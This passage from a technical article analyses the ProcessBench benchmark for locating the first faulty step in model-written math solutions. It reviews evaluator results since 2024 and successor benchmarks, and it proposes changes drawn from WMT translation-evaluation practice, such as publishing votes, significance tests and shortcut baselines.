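Three experts labeled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined, until three had given the same label. The researchers discarded roughly 30 percent of the solutions, most of them because five experts couldn't reach that agreement. They also discarded the few solutions (under 1 percent) with a wrong final answer in which the experts had found no error.

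| Source | Solutions kept | Faulty step despite a right answer | First three experts agreed: faulty solutions | First three experts agreed: sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 400 | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 1,000 | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 1,000 | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 1,000 | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

### Wrong steps behind right answers

The third column contains the project's best-known finding. Of the 500 Omni-MATH solutions with a correct final answer, 259 contained a step that the experts rejected. Training that rewards only the final answer would have reinforced those 259 solutions along with the rest.

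The 51.8 percent includes some solutions with no false statements, because a missing justification also counts as an error. For example, a solution is faulty if it gets the right answer only by extending a pattern from a few small cases. That is a fair standard for an Olympiad. On the other hand, experts disagreed more often about faulty solutions, so discarding the disputed ones probably removed more faulty solutions than sound ones.

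The solvers were also open models from 2024 that answered without long reasoning. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) ran their own evaluator on a widely used set of training solutions that had been checked only by final answer. They estimated that 7.0 percent had faulty reasoning, close to what experts found. The problems differed from those in ProcessBench, so comparing the two benchmarks' figures doesn't show how much solvers have improved.

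Rewarding final answers has produced much of the recent progress in mathematical reasoning. But it can't teach a model to avoid a bad step that happens to lead to the right number, and it can't be used for proofs, which have no final number to check.

### The score

For each of the four sources, Zheng and colleagues calculate an evaluator's accuracy on faulty solutions, a, and on sound ones, b. The score is their harmonic mean:

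F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

An evaluator that finds the first error in 80 percent of faulty solutions and passes 60 percent of sound ones has an F1 of 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 / 1.4, or 0.69. One that always answers "correct" has an accuracy of 0 on faulty solutions and 1 on sound ones, so its F1 is 0, although its overall accuracy on GSM8K would be 48 percent. This F1 combines the two accuracies, whereas the F1 in the first section combines precision and recall. The final score is the unweighted average of the F1 scores on the four sources, usually multiplied by 100.

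On a faulty solution, the evaluator must identify the exact step where the solution first goes wrong. A critic ends its review with the number of that step. For a PRM, the answer is the first step whose score falls below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the PRM in the first section that gave the baker's three steps 0.98, 0.04 and 0.03 would select the faulty subtraction, which is step 1 counting from 0.

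### Results since 2024

The first six rows of the table show the original 2024 results. The last two show results for later PRMs, one from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* and one that Zhang, Jiao and colleagues describe in *GPRM* (2026).

| Evaluator | Kind | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
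| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Critic | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (2025) | PRM | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| GPRM-14B (2026) | PRM | 74.7 | 75.3 | 75.8 |

In 2024, process reward models (PRMs), which are trained to judge reasoning steps, did worse than good general-purpose models prompted to do the same task, and most PRMs' performance dropped sharply on hard problems. The best PRM was trained on PRM800K, a dataset of human step labels. Math-Shepherd instead labels a step by whether completions from that point reach the right answer. These labels are often wrong on problems like those in Omni-MATH, where half of the solutions with right answers contain a faulty step.

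General models also fell short, because they were too lenient. Llama-3.3-70B passed 90.5 percent of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but found the error in only 28.2 percent of the faulty ones.

PRMs have since improved, though not much in the past two years. When GPRM-14B judges a step, it reads the whole solution, including later steps, and its own verdicts on earlier steps. Seeing the later steps helps it recognise a detour that the solution later uses. Zhang and colleagues report that it beats strong baselines on ProcessBench by 5.4 points, but that lead is over a PRM that scores 70.4. Their results also include GenPRM-7B, which scores 74.3 with half as many parameters. Even a small general model, Qwen3-8B, now comes close, scoring 72.3 in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) with a method that controls how strict it is.

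Few frontier models have standard ProcessBench scores. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) reports that FARE-20B, an open model trained for evaluation, beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B by 6.1 points and matched GPT-5. This implies that FARE-20B and GPT-5 both scored about 84, lower than o1-mini's 87.9 from the year before, though the prompts and settings may differ.

One reason for the lack of interest may be that the test has become easy. Wu and colleagues measured how often evaluators identify the exact step, how often they come within one step, and how often they at least tell a faulty solution from a sound one. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-120b, with a vote over eight runs. OPV-Bench is a newer set of 2,200 solutions from stronger models, shortened to their essential steps.

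| Criterion | ProcessBench | OPV-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Exact step | 84.7 | 57.9 |
| Within one step | 90.4 | 66.8 |
| Faulty or sound | 96.2 | 75.6 |

On ProcessBench, the model almost always detects that something is wrong, and when it mislocates the error, it is off by a single step about half the time. Experts often disagreed about the location too, so it is unclear how much room for improvement is left. The same model misjudges a quarter of the newer solutions outright.

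Giving gpt-oss-120b the verified final answer raised its exact accuracy on OPV-Bench from 57.9 to 61.0 percent but lowered it slightly on ProcessBench, from 84.7 to 83.3 percent. This fits the finding by Krumdick and colleagues that a reference helps a judge most with questions the judge can't answer itself.

### Picking answers and finding errors

Best-of-N selection and ProcessBench favoured different PRMs, as noted in the second section, but the full figures from *The Lessons* make the conflict look smaller. All four PRMs started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The best-of-8 column shows the percentage of correct final answers, averaged over seven benchmarks.

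| Source of the step labels | Best of 8 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completions, Qwen team's data | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| LLM judge | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Completions, Math-Shepherd data | 64.3 | 28.9 |

The first three PRMs in the table rank in opposite orders on the two tests, but the fourth is the worst on both. The first and third differ by 16.4 points on ProcessBench but only 1.0 on best-of-8, and more than two thirds of that one point comes from a single benchmark, Minerva Math. None of the four did better than taking the most common of the eight answers, which gives 66.2. Best-of-8 hardly separated these PRMs, so a developer shouldn't rely much on its ranking.

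ProcessBench and best-of-N results can still diverge for a real reason. A PRM that marks down a right answer because its derivation is faulty can score lower in best-of-N, which checks only the final answer. ProcessBench has 521 solutions with a right answer and a faulty derivation. Among those from Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data found the wrong step in 1.2 percent, the one trained on human labels in 28.2 percent, and the later Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B in 64.5 percent.

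Some PRMs seem to judge the final answer instead of the steps. In four of the published PRMs that the Qwen team examined, the last step had the lowest score in more than 40 percent of solutions. This matters because best-of-N needs one score per solution, and developers usually take the product or the minimum of the step scores. If the step scores are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, the product is 0.32, the minimum is 0.4 and the last score is 0.9. The last score worked best for PRMs trained on completions, which makes sense if each score predicts whether the solution will reach a correct answer. The product or the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on human or LLM verdicts.

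*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows what a developer could miss by using best-of-N alone. The researchers trained a PRM on both human step labels and final-answer labels, then trained versions without one or the other. They also used each version in reinforcement learning and measured the trained model's average accuracy on six benchmarks.

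| Labels used | Best-of-N | ProcessBench | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps and final answers | 74.4 | 65.8 | 65.4 |
| Final answers only | 74.2 | 56.2 | 61.6 |
| Steps only | 72.0 | 58.3 | 59.8 |

Leaving out the step labels lowered the PRM's best-of-N score by a negligible 0.2 points, but it lowered the ProcessBench score by 9.6 and the score after training with the PRM as a reward by 3.8. Training without a PRM, using a program that checks final answers, reached 63.0, so only the PRM with both step and final-answer labels was worth using. ProcessBench isn't a reliable guide to training results either, since the PRM with only step labels beat the one with only final-answer labels on ProcessBench but did worse as a reward. The differences after training come from a single experiment, so they may be partly due to chance.

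### What the successors add

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) shows which kinds of error an evaluator misses, which a ProcessBench score doesn't. It uses the nine classes of planted error mentioned in the second section and has 6,216 cases with a label for every step. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and found more than 92 percent of GPT-4o's changes correct. People scored 83.8 and the best of 25 models scored 68.8, though GPRM-14B has since reached 74.6. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.6 on false statements made with great confidence but only 50.4 on redundant steps. A redundant step isn't wrong, so the low score there matters only to a developer who wants concise solutions.

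The planted errors may not resemble those models make on their own, and ProcessBench's solvers are out of date. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 80 recent Olympiad problems, most of which require a proof, and experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. The table compares scores on the same task, finding the first error.

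| Evaluator | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| GPT-5 | about 84 | 69.7 |

The weak evaluators accept nearly every solution. Llama's accuracy is about 98 percent on sound solutions and 1 percent on faulty ones. In one typical case, Gemini proved an equation for a single value and then used it for all values, and an open evaluator accepted the step.

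A score of 37.3 is poor but well above chance. Pandit and colleagues describe the PRMs' results as worse than guessing, but their figure of 50 for a guesser applies to yes-or-no verdicts. With about nine steps per solution, someone who tossed a coin to decide whether each solution was faulty, then picked the faulty step at random, would score about 10.

An evaluator's score also depends on how it is prompted. When the researchers asked GPT-5 for a verdict on every step and took the first step it marked "incorrect" as its answer, its score rose from 69.7 to 75.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10 points, but several weaker models scored lower. On the related task of judging every step, letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer raised its score from 61.5 to 74.6. For the smaller gpt-oss model, taking a majority vote over up to 16 short runs gave almost no improvement.

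Long proofs also raise doubts about labelling only the first error. Suppose a proof has a minor notation error in step 2 and a fatal gap in step 9. An evaluator that misses the notation error but reports the gap is more useful than one that reports only the notation error, but ProcessBench's rule would count it as wrong. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore had experts read all 888 language-model proofs in the VerifierBench set to the end and separate fatal errors from those that a small correction would fix.

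The researchers also had another model compare the evaluators' reasons with the experts' analysis. GPT-5.5 accepted 79 percent of the valid proofs and rejected 73 percent of the invalid ones, but it rejected only 55 percent of the invalid proofs for the right reason. Counting only those rejections lowers its score from 76.0 to 64.9, just behind the best result, 65.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96 percent of the valid proofs but rejected only 38 percent of the invalid ones. These scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately chose proofs on which a verifier model gave inconsistent verdicts. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

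Their own verifier runs eight times and accepts a proof only if every run does. If each run has a 30 percent chance of catching a fatal flaw and the runs are independent, eight runs will catch it 94 percent of the time. But the rule also rejects more valid proofs. If each run wrongly rejects 5 percent of them, eight independent runs would reject 34 percent.

Other successors take the format outside mathematics. LSR-Ben, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), contains 3,595 solutions to problems in science and logic. PRMs, most of them trained only on mathematics, found errors much less reliably there. They tended to overlook errors, whereas general models reported too many. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) applies the same idea to models that use tools such as web search. GPT-5.2-Chat correctly located the first error 61 percent of the time, on average across the benchmark's four sets of tasks.

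## What WMT practice would change in ProcessBench

ProcessBench's successors mostly use harder problems and newer solutions. WMT's experience also suggests changes to the method, several of which need no new labels. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong, especially on Olympiad problems, and that discarding disputed solutions may have removed some particularly hard problems. The other criticisms in this comparison are inferences from WMT's practice, not published findings about ProcessBench.

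ProcessBench does better than WMT at collecting several judgments of each item. It has three to five expert votes on every solution. The human evaluation for WMT's 2026 translation contest contains 102,060 ratings, but only 19 percent of the translated segments got more than one, according to *In the Blind* (2026), which describes an entry in that contest.

### Votes and disputed solutions

ProcessBench reduces the experts' votes on each solution to one label. The first three votes were unanimous for only 47.8 percent of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions. For another 26.6 percent, two of five experts disagreed with the final label. An evaluator that agrees with either of those two scores zero, the same as one that picks a wrong step at random. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions on which no answer received more than two of five votes.

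WMT keeps its second ratings as a human baseline. In the 2025 task of marking errors in translations, the second ratings had an average F1 of 47.5 percent, while the best primary entry had 13.5 percent (over a slightly different set of languages). The 47.5 may be too high, though. *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) warns that the two ratings are not guaranteed to come from different people.

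We can estimate a similar baseline for ProcessBench from its published vote counts. If the first three experts agreed, the first expert's vote matched the final label. If it took a fourth expert, two of the first three had chosen that label, so the first expert matched it with a probability of 2/3. If it took a fifth, the probability is 1/2. For faulty Omni-MATH solutions, this gives

0.478 + 0.256 × 2/3 + 0.266 × 1/2 = 0.78

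The same calculation gives 0.92 for sound solutions, and the F1 is 85. The table compares these estimates with the scores of o1-mini, the best evaluator in the original tests.

| Source | One expert, estimated | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92 | 93 |
| MATH | 90 | 89 |
| OlympiadBench | 87 | 87 |
| Omni-MATH | 85 | 82 |
| Average | 88 | 88 |

o1-mini, a model from 2024, thus already matched the estimate for a single expert. The estimate probably favours the experts, because each expert's vote helped decide the label and they could consult reference solutions. A higher score may therefore be hard to interpret, though the match doesn't prove that o1-mini checks mathematics as well as an expert, since the disputed solutions are missing.

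ProcessBench should publish every expert's vote, including votes on the solutions it discarded. Each evaluator could then get a separate score on disputed solutions, such as the share of experts who gave the same answer as the evaluator.

### Close scores

Omni-MATH has only 241 sound solutions. If an evaluator passes 80 percent of them, the 95 percent margin of error is about 5 points. The margin is about 3 points for the Omni-MATH F1, which also counts the 759 faulty solutions, and about 1.5 points for the average F1 over all four sources. GPRM-14B's lead over GenPRM-7B, 75.8 to 74.3, is therefore too small to show which is better without a significance test.

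Both evaluators judge the same solutions, so the significance test should compare them solution by solution, as WMT's does. Suppose evaluator A passes 193 of the 241 sound solutions and evaluator B passes 183. Only A is right on 20 solutions, and only B is right on 10. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10 percent of the time, so A's 4-point lead isn't significant at the usual 5 percent level.

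Zheng and colleagues also used the test itself to choose the cut-off for the two Skywork PRMs, taking the one with the highest F1 on GSM8K. The GSM8K result is therefore a best case, and a cut-off that suits grade-school problems may be wrong for Olympiad problems. This may partly explain why Skywork-PRM-7B scored 70.8 on GSM8K but 21.0 on Omni-MATH.

Garland and Berger examine this problem by plotting an evaluator's result at every possible cut-off. In their example, two evaluators separate good translations from bad ones about equally well overall. One has a slightly higher peak, but the other stays near its peak over a wider range of cut-offs, so it is safer when the right cut-off is unknown. ProcessBench could publish such curves for PRMs and choose the cut-off on a separate set of solutions.

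### Baselines without the necessary information

Zheng and colleagues tested PRMs and critics but no sentinels. Yet a step's position alone gives some information about whether it contains the first error, because many first errors occur early, in steps 0 to 3 for GSM8K and MATH and steps 1 to 5 for the two harder sources.

If a fifth of the errors in Omni-MATH solutions were in the same step, say step 2, a position-only sentinel could score an F1 of 19 without reading the mathematics, by flagging 69 percent of solutions at random and always naming step 2. It would find 14 percent of the errors and pass 31 percent of the correct solutions. In the original tests, four of the six PRMs scored between 15.8 and 21.0 on Omni-MATH. The one-fifth share is an assumption, but the real share is easy to count. If it is close to one fifth, those four PRMs did about as well as the sentinel would.

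Another sentinel could solve the problem itself and check only the final answer of the given solution. If it always solved the problem correctly and named step 2 whenever the answer was wrong, it would pass every sound Omni-MATH solution and find 13 percent of the errors. Its F1 would be 23, close to Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B's 23.8.

We should interpret a sentinel that sees the solution without the problem differently from WMT's translation-only sentinel. The step "48 − 5 = 41" and the false cosine identity in the previous section's example are wrong whatever the problem was. A high score would therefore show only that most of the test's errors can be found without the problem, not that the test is flawed. The remaining errors, such as a misread number of rolls per tray, would make a useful separate test.

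### Several solutions to the same problem

Unlike WMT, which compares translations of the same source, ProcessBench scores each solution separately. An evaluator can therefore raise its score by predicting errors more often on hard problems, or by recognising which model wrote the solution.

The second shortcut could be effective on GSM8K. Qwen2-1.5B wrote 37 faulty solutions and 4 sound ones, while Qwen2.5-72B wrote 2 faulty and 21 sound. An evaluator that looked only at which model wrote each solution, and guessed the more common label for that model, would correctly label 68.5 percent of the solutions as faulty or sound, though it couldn't identify the wrong step. The shortcut is much weaker on Omni-MATH, where all the models wrote mostly faulty solutions.

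Comparing a sound and a faulty solution to the same problem from the same model would remove both shortcuts. For a PRM, the test could count how often the lowest step score is higher in the sound solution. For a critic, it could count the pairs in which the critic passes the sound solution and finds the error in the faulty one. Two solutions of each kind for 100 problems would give 400 such pairs. Such comparisons are also closer to best-of-N selection. Labelling each solution might take less time, because experts would have to understand each problem only once.

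### New solutions every year

ProcessBench's solutions date from 2024, whereas WMT collects new translations for every contest. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced the 21st edition, with nine new language pairs. New material also makes it harder to train on the test data. In 2026 the public leaderboard for error marking compared entries with a simple automatic baseline's output, so teams couldn't use it to tune their evaluators to the human labels. WMT (2026) also limited each team to ten uploads. ProcessBench's labels have been public for two years, and a model may have seen them in training.

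Building a new mathematics test set each year would take a lot of expert time, since experts spent more than 500 hours on the 200 solutions in Hard2Verify. If 100 of 200 new solutions were sound, an accuracy of 80 percent on those 100 would have a margin of error of 8 points, so the organisers would have to pool results from several years to distinguish evaluators with similar scores. Scores from different years also wouldn't be comparable unless the organisers ran some old evaluators on each new set.

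### How WMT scores marked errors

In WMT's closest equivalent to ProcessBench, evaluators mark the faulty words in a translation and classify each error as major or minor. An evaluator often marks a few words too many or too few, so WMT gives partial credit.

In 2025 the score was a character-level F1. Precision was the share of characters the evaluator marked that people had also marked, and recall was the share of characters people marked that the evaluator had also marked. A character marked with the wrong severity earned half credit (Lavie and colleagues).

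Perrella and colleagues object that this rule gives long errors more weight than short ones, although WMT's raters judge errors by severity, not length. They instead match each error the evaluator marks with at most one human error. Each matched pair gets a precision and a recall based on the characters the two errors share, and every error counts equally in the average. WMT adopted this method in 2026, but gave a minor error a quarter of the weight of a major one.

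The translation "I don't speak Spanish!" from the first section shows the difference. A rater marked "Spanish" as a major error, and "I" and the exclamation mark as minor ones. Suppose an evaluator marks only "speak Spanish" and calls it a major error.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any overlap counts in full | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Characters (WMT 2025) | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
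| Matched errors, equal weights | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Matched errors, weighted by severity (WMT 2026) | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The evaluator missed two of the three errors, but its recall under the 2025 rule is 0.78 because the error it found, "Spanish", has seven of the nine characters that the rater marked.

Perrella and colleagues tested the rules with sentinels of their own. They took the error spans that four language models had marked and extended each one by some characters on both sides. Scores rose under the rule that counts any overlap in full, so an evaluator could score well by marking half the sentence. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of LLM evaluators for translation, uses a version of this rule but checks its results under others.

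They also deleted some of the marked errors at random. This raised the F1 when they calculated it for each translation and averaged the results, because a translation with no errors scores 1 if the evaluator marks nothing. In WMT's 2025 Bhojpuri data, 75 percent of the translations had no marked errors, so an evaluator that never marked anything would average 0.75. Pooling all errors before calculating the F1 solves this. One version of the entry AutoLQA ranked last of 13 evaluators with pooling and first without it.

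ProcessBench avoids this trap by calculating accuracy separately for faulty and sound solutions.

### Credit for a near miss

WMT's rule would give no credit to an evaluator that names the step next to the faulty one, because the two steps don't overlap. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) points out that character F1 gives zero to any marked span that doesn't overlap the reference, however small the span is. Partial credit in ProcessBench would need another basis, such as the distance between the steps or the experts' votes.

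Suppose three experts find the first error in step 4 and two find it in step 5. The table shows the credit for two near misses. Under the last rule, an answer's credit is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer.

| Rule | Evaluator names step 5 | Evaluator names step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (ProcessBench) | 0 | 0 |
| Character overlap | 0 | 0 |
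| Half credit for a neighbouring step | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Credit by votes | 0.67 | 0 |

Credit for distance would raise the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b on ProcessBench from 84.7 to 87.6 percent, since Wu and colleagues found it within one step of the error in 90.4 percent of cases. The serious drawback is that it would also help the position-only sentinel. If steps 1, 2 and 3 each contain a fifth of the errors, always naming step 2 would raise that sentinel's best possible F1 from 19 to 30. Credit by votes rewards only answers that an expert gave, although with just five votes, one careless expert would influence the result.

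### Sound or faulty

Many users only need to know whether a solution contains an error, not where it is. A company that filters training data, for example, may only want to discard faulty solutions. In 2026, WMT added a similar yes-or-no task for translations, detecting error-free segments. A segment counts as error-free if its human score is at least 85 out of 100 and the rater marked no errors (WMT). WMT automatically enters evaluators that mark errors, and counts any marked error as a "no". ProcessBench could do the same by treating the answer −1 as "sound" and any step number as "faulty".

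WMT scores the task with the Matthews correlation coefficient because it expects one of the two classes to be much larger than the other:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of error-free items that the evaluator passes, TN the number of faulty items it flags, FP the number of faulty items it passes, and FN the number of error-free items it flags. The result is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for random ones. WMT also runs a baseline that rejects everything, for which the formula gives 0/0, counted as 0 by convention.

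Suppose an evaluator is right about 80 percent of both the sound and the faulty Omni-MATH solutions. It correctly accepts 193 sound solutions (TP) and rejects 607 faulty ones (TN), but it also accepts 152 faulty solutions (FP) and rejects 48 sound ones (FN), so its MCC is 0.54. The MCC would be 0.60 with equal numbers of sound and faulty solutions, and 0.31 if only 5 percent were sound. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies is 0.80 in all three cases. MCC is therefore more informative about one mix of solutions, while the harmonic mean is better for comparing sources with different mixes.

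Without step numbers, ProcessBench would also reward evaluators that check only the final answer. Such an evaluator, if it solved every problem correctly, would pass all 241 sound Omni-MATH solutions and flag 500 of the 759 faulty ones. Its MCC would be 0.56, higher than that of the evaluator that is right 80 percent of the time. ProcessBench should therefore calculate MCC only on solutions with a correct final answer, where this evaluator would get 0. Omni-MATH has 500 such solutions, 259 faulty and 241 sound. GSM8K has only 7 faulty solutions with a correct final answer, too few for a useful result.

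### The case for the present design

Mathematical steps are usually more clearly right or wrong than translations. Raters can reasonably disagree about whether writing "I" for "we" is a major error, but not about whether 48 − 5 is 41. The first three experts all agreed on 80 to 96 percent of the sound solutions. Exact match also needs no severity weights or matching procedure, so two laboratories will calculate the same score from the same answers.

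One advantage of ProcessBench requiring the exact location of an error is that an evaluator's mistakes can't cancel out. Perrella and colleagues found that people were usually better than language models at marking errors in four older test sets, although automatic evaluators had matched or beaten people at giving scores on the same data. Perrella and colleagues suggest that scores hide some mistakes, because an evaluator that misses a real error and reports a false one elsewhere can still arrive at the right total.

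Unlike translation, mathematics can also get labels from a formal proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. To label a solution, a person or a language model first translates each step into the checker's language. If the checker accepts a proof of the translated statement, the statement is true. If it accepts a proof of its negation, the step is false. For the cosine identity, the counterexample θ = 30° is enough to prove the negation. If neither proof succeeds, the step stays unlabelled.

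Labels from a formal checker need no vote, but they cover only part of what ProcessBench tests. Translating a step into formal language can change its meaning, so the checker labels a different claim. A checker might also prove a formula that the solution only extrapolated from a few small cases, although experts would reject that step. Refuting step 5 shows only that the first error is in step 5 or earlier. Formal checking would probably be most useful for settling disputes over calculations, with experts still judging gaps in the argument.

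### Changes in order of priority

This ranking is based on each change's likely benefit relative to the effort it requires. The first four changes need no new expert labels if the original votes still exist.

| Priority | Change | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish all votes, restore the disputed solutions as a separate set and report a human baseline | Little, if the votes still exist | Zheng and colleagues concede the possible bias; the remedy is inferred |
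| 2 | Report margins of error and test differences solution by solution | A short program and each evaluator's answers | Inferred from WMT |
| 3 | Add sentinels that see only positions, only the final answer or only the solution | A few hours of computing | Inferred from WMT |
| 4 | Report MCC on solutions with a right final answer | Almost nothing | Inferred from WMT |
| 5 | Label about 200 new solutions a year, several per problem, and keep the labels secret until evaluators have answered | 500 expert hours or more a year, at Hard2Verify's pace | Successors already use newer solutions; the yearly cycle is inferred |
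| 6 | Use formal checkers on disputed calculations | Computing, and experts to check the translations | Inferred |
| 7 | Give credit by votes as a secondary score | Almost nothing once the votes are public | Inferred; WMT's own rule doesn't transfer |

The order of these changes depends on the purpose. The first four may be enough for choosing among small PRMs. For comparing the strongest current evaluators, new solutions should come first, because the 2024 solutions are no longer difficult for them and better statistics can't fix that.
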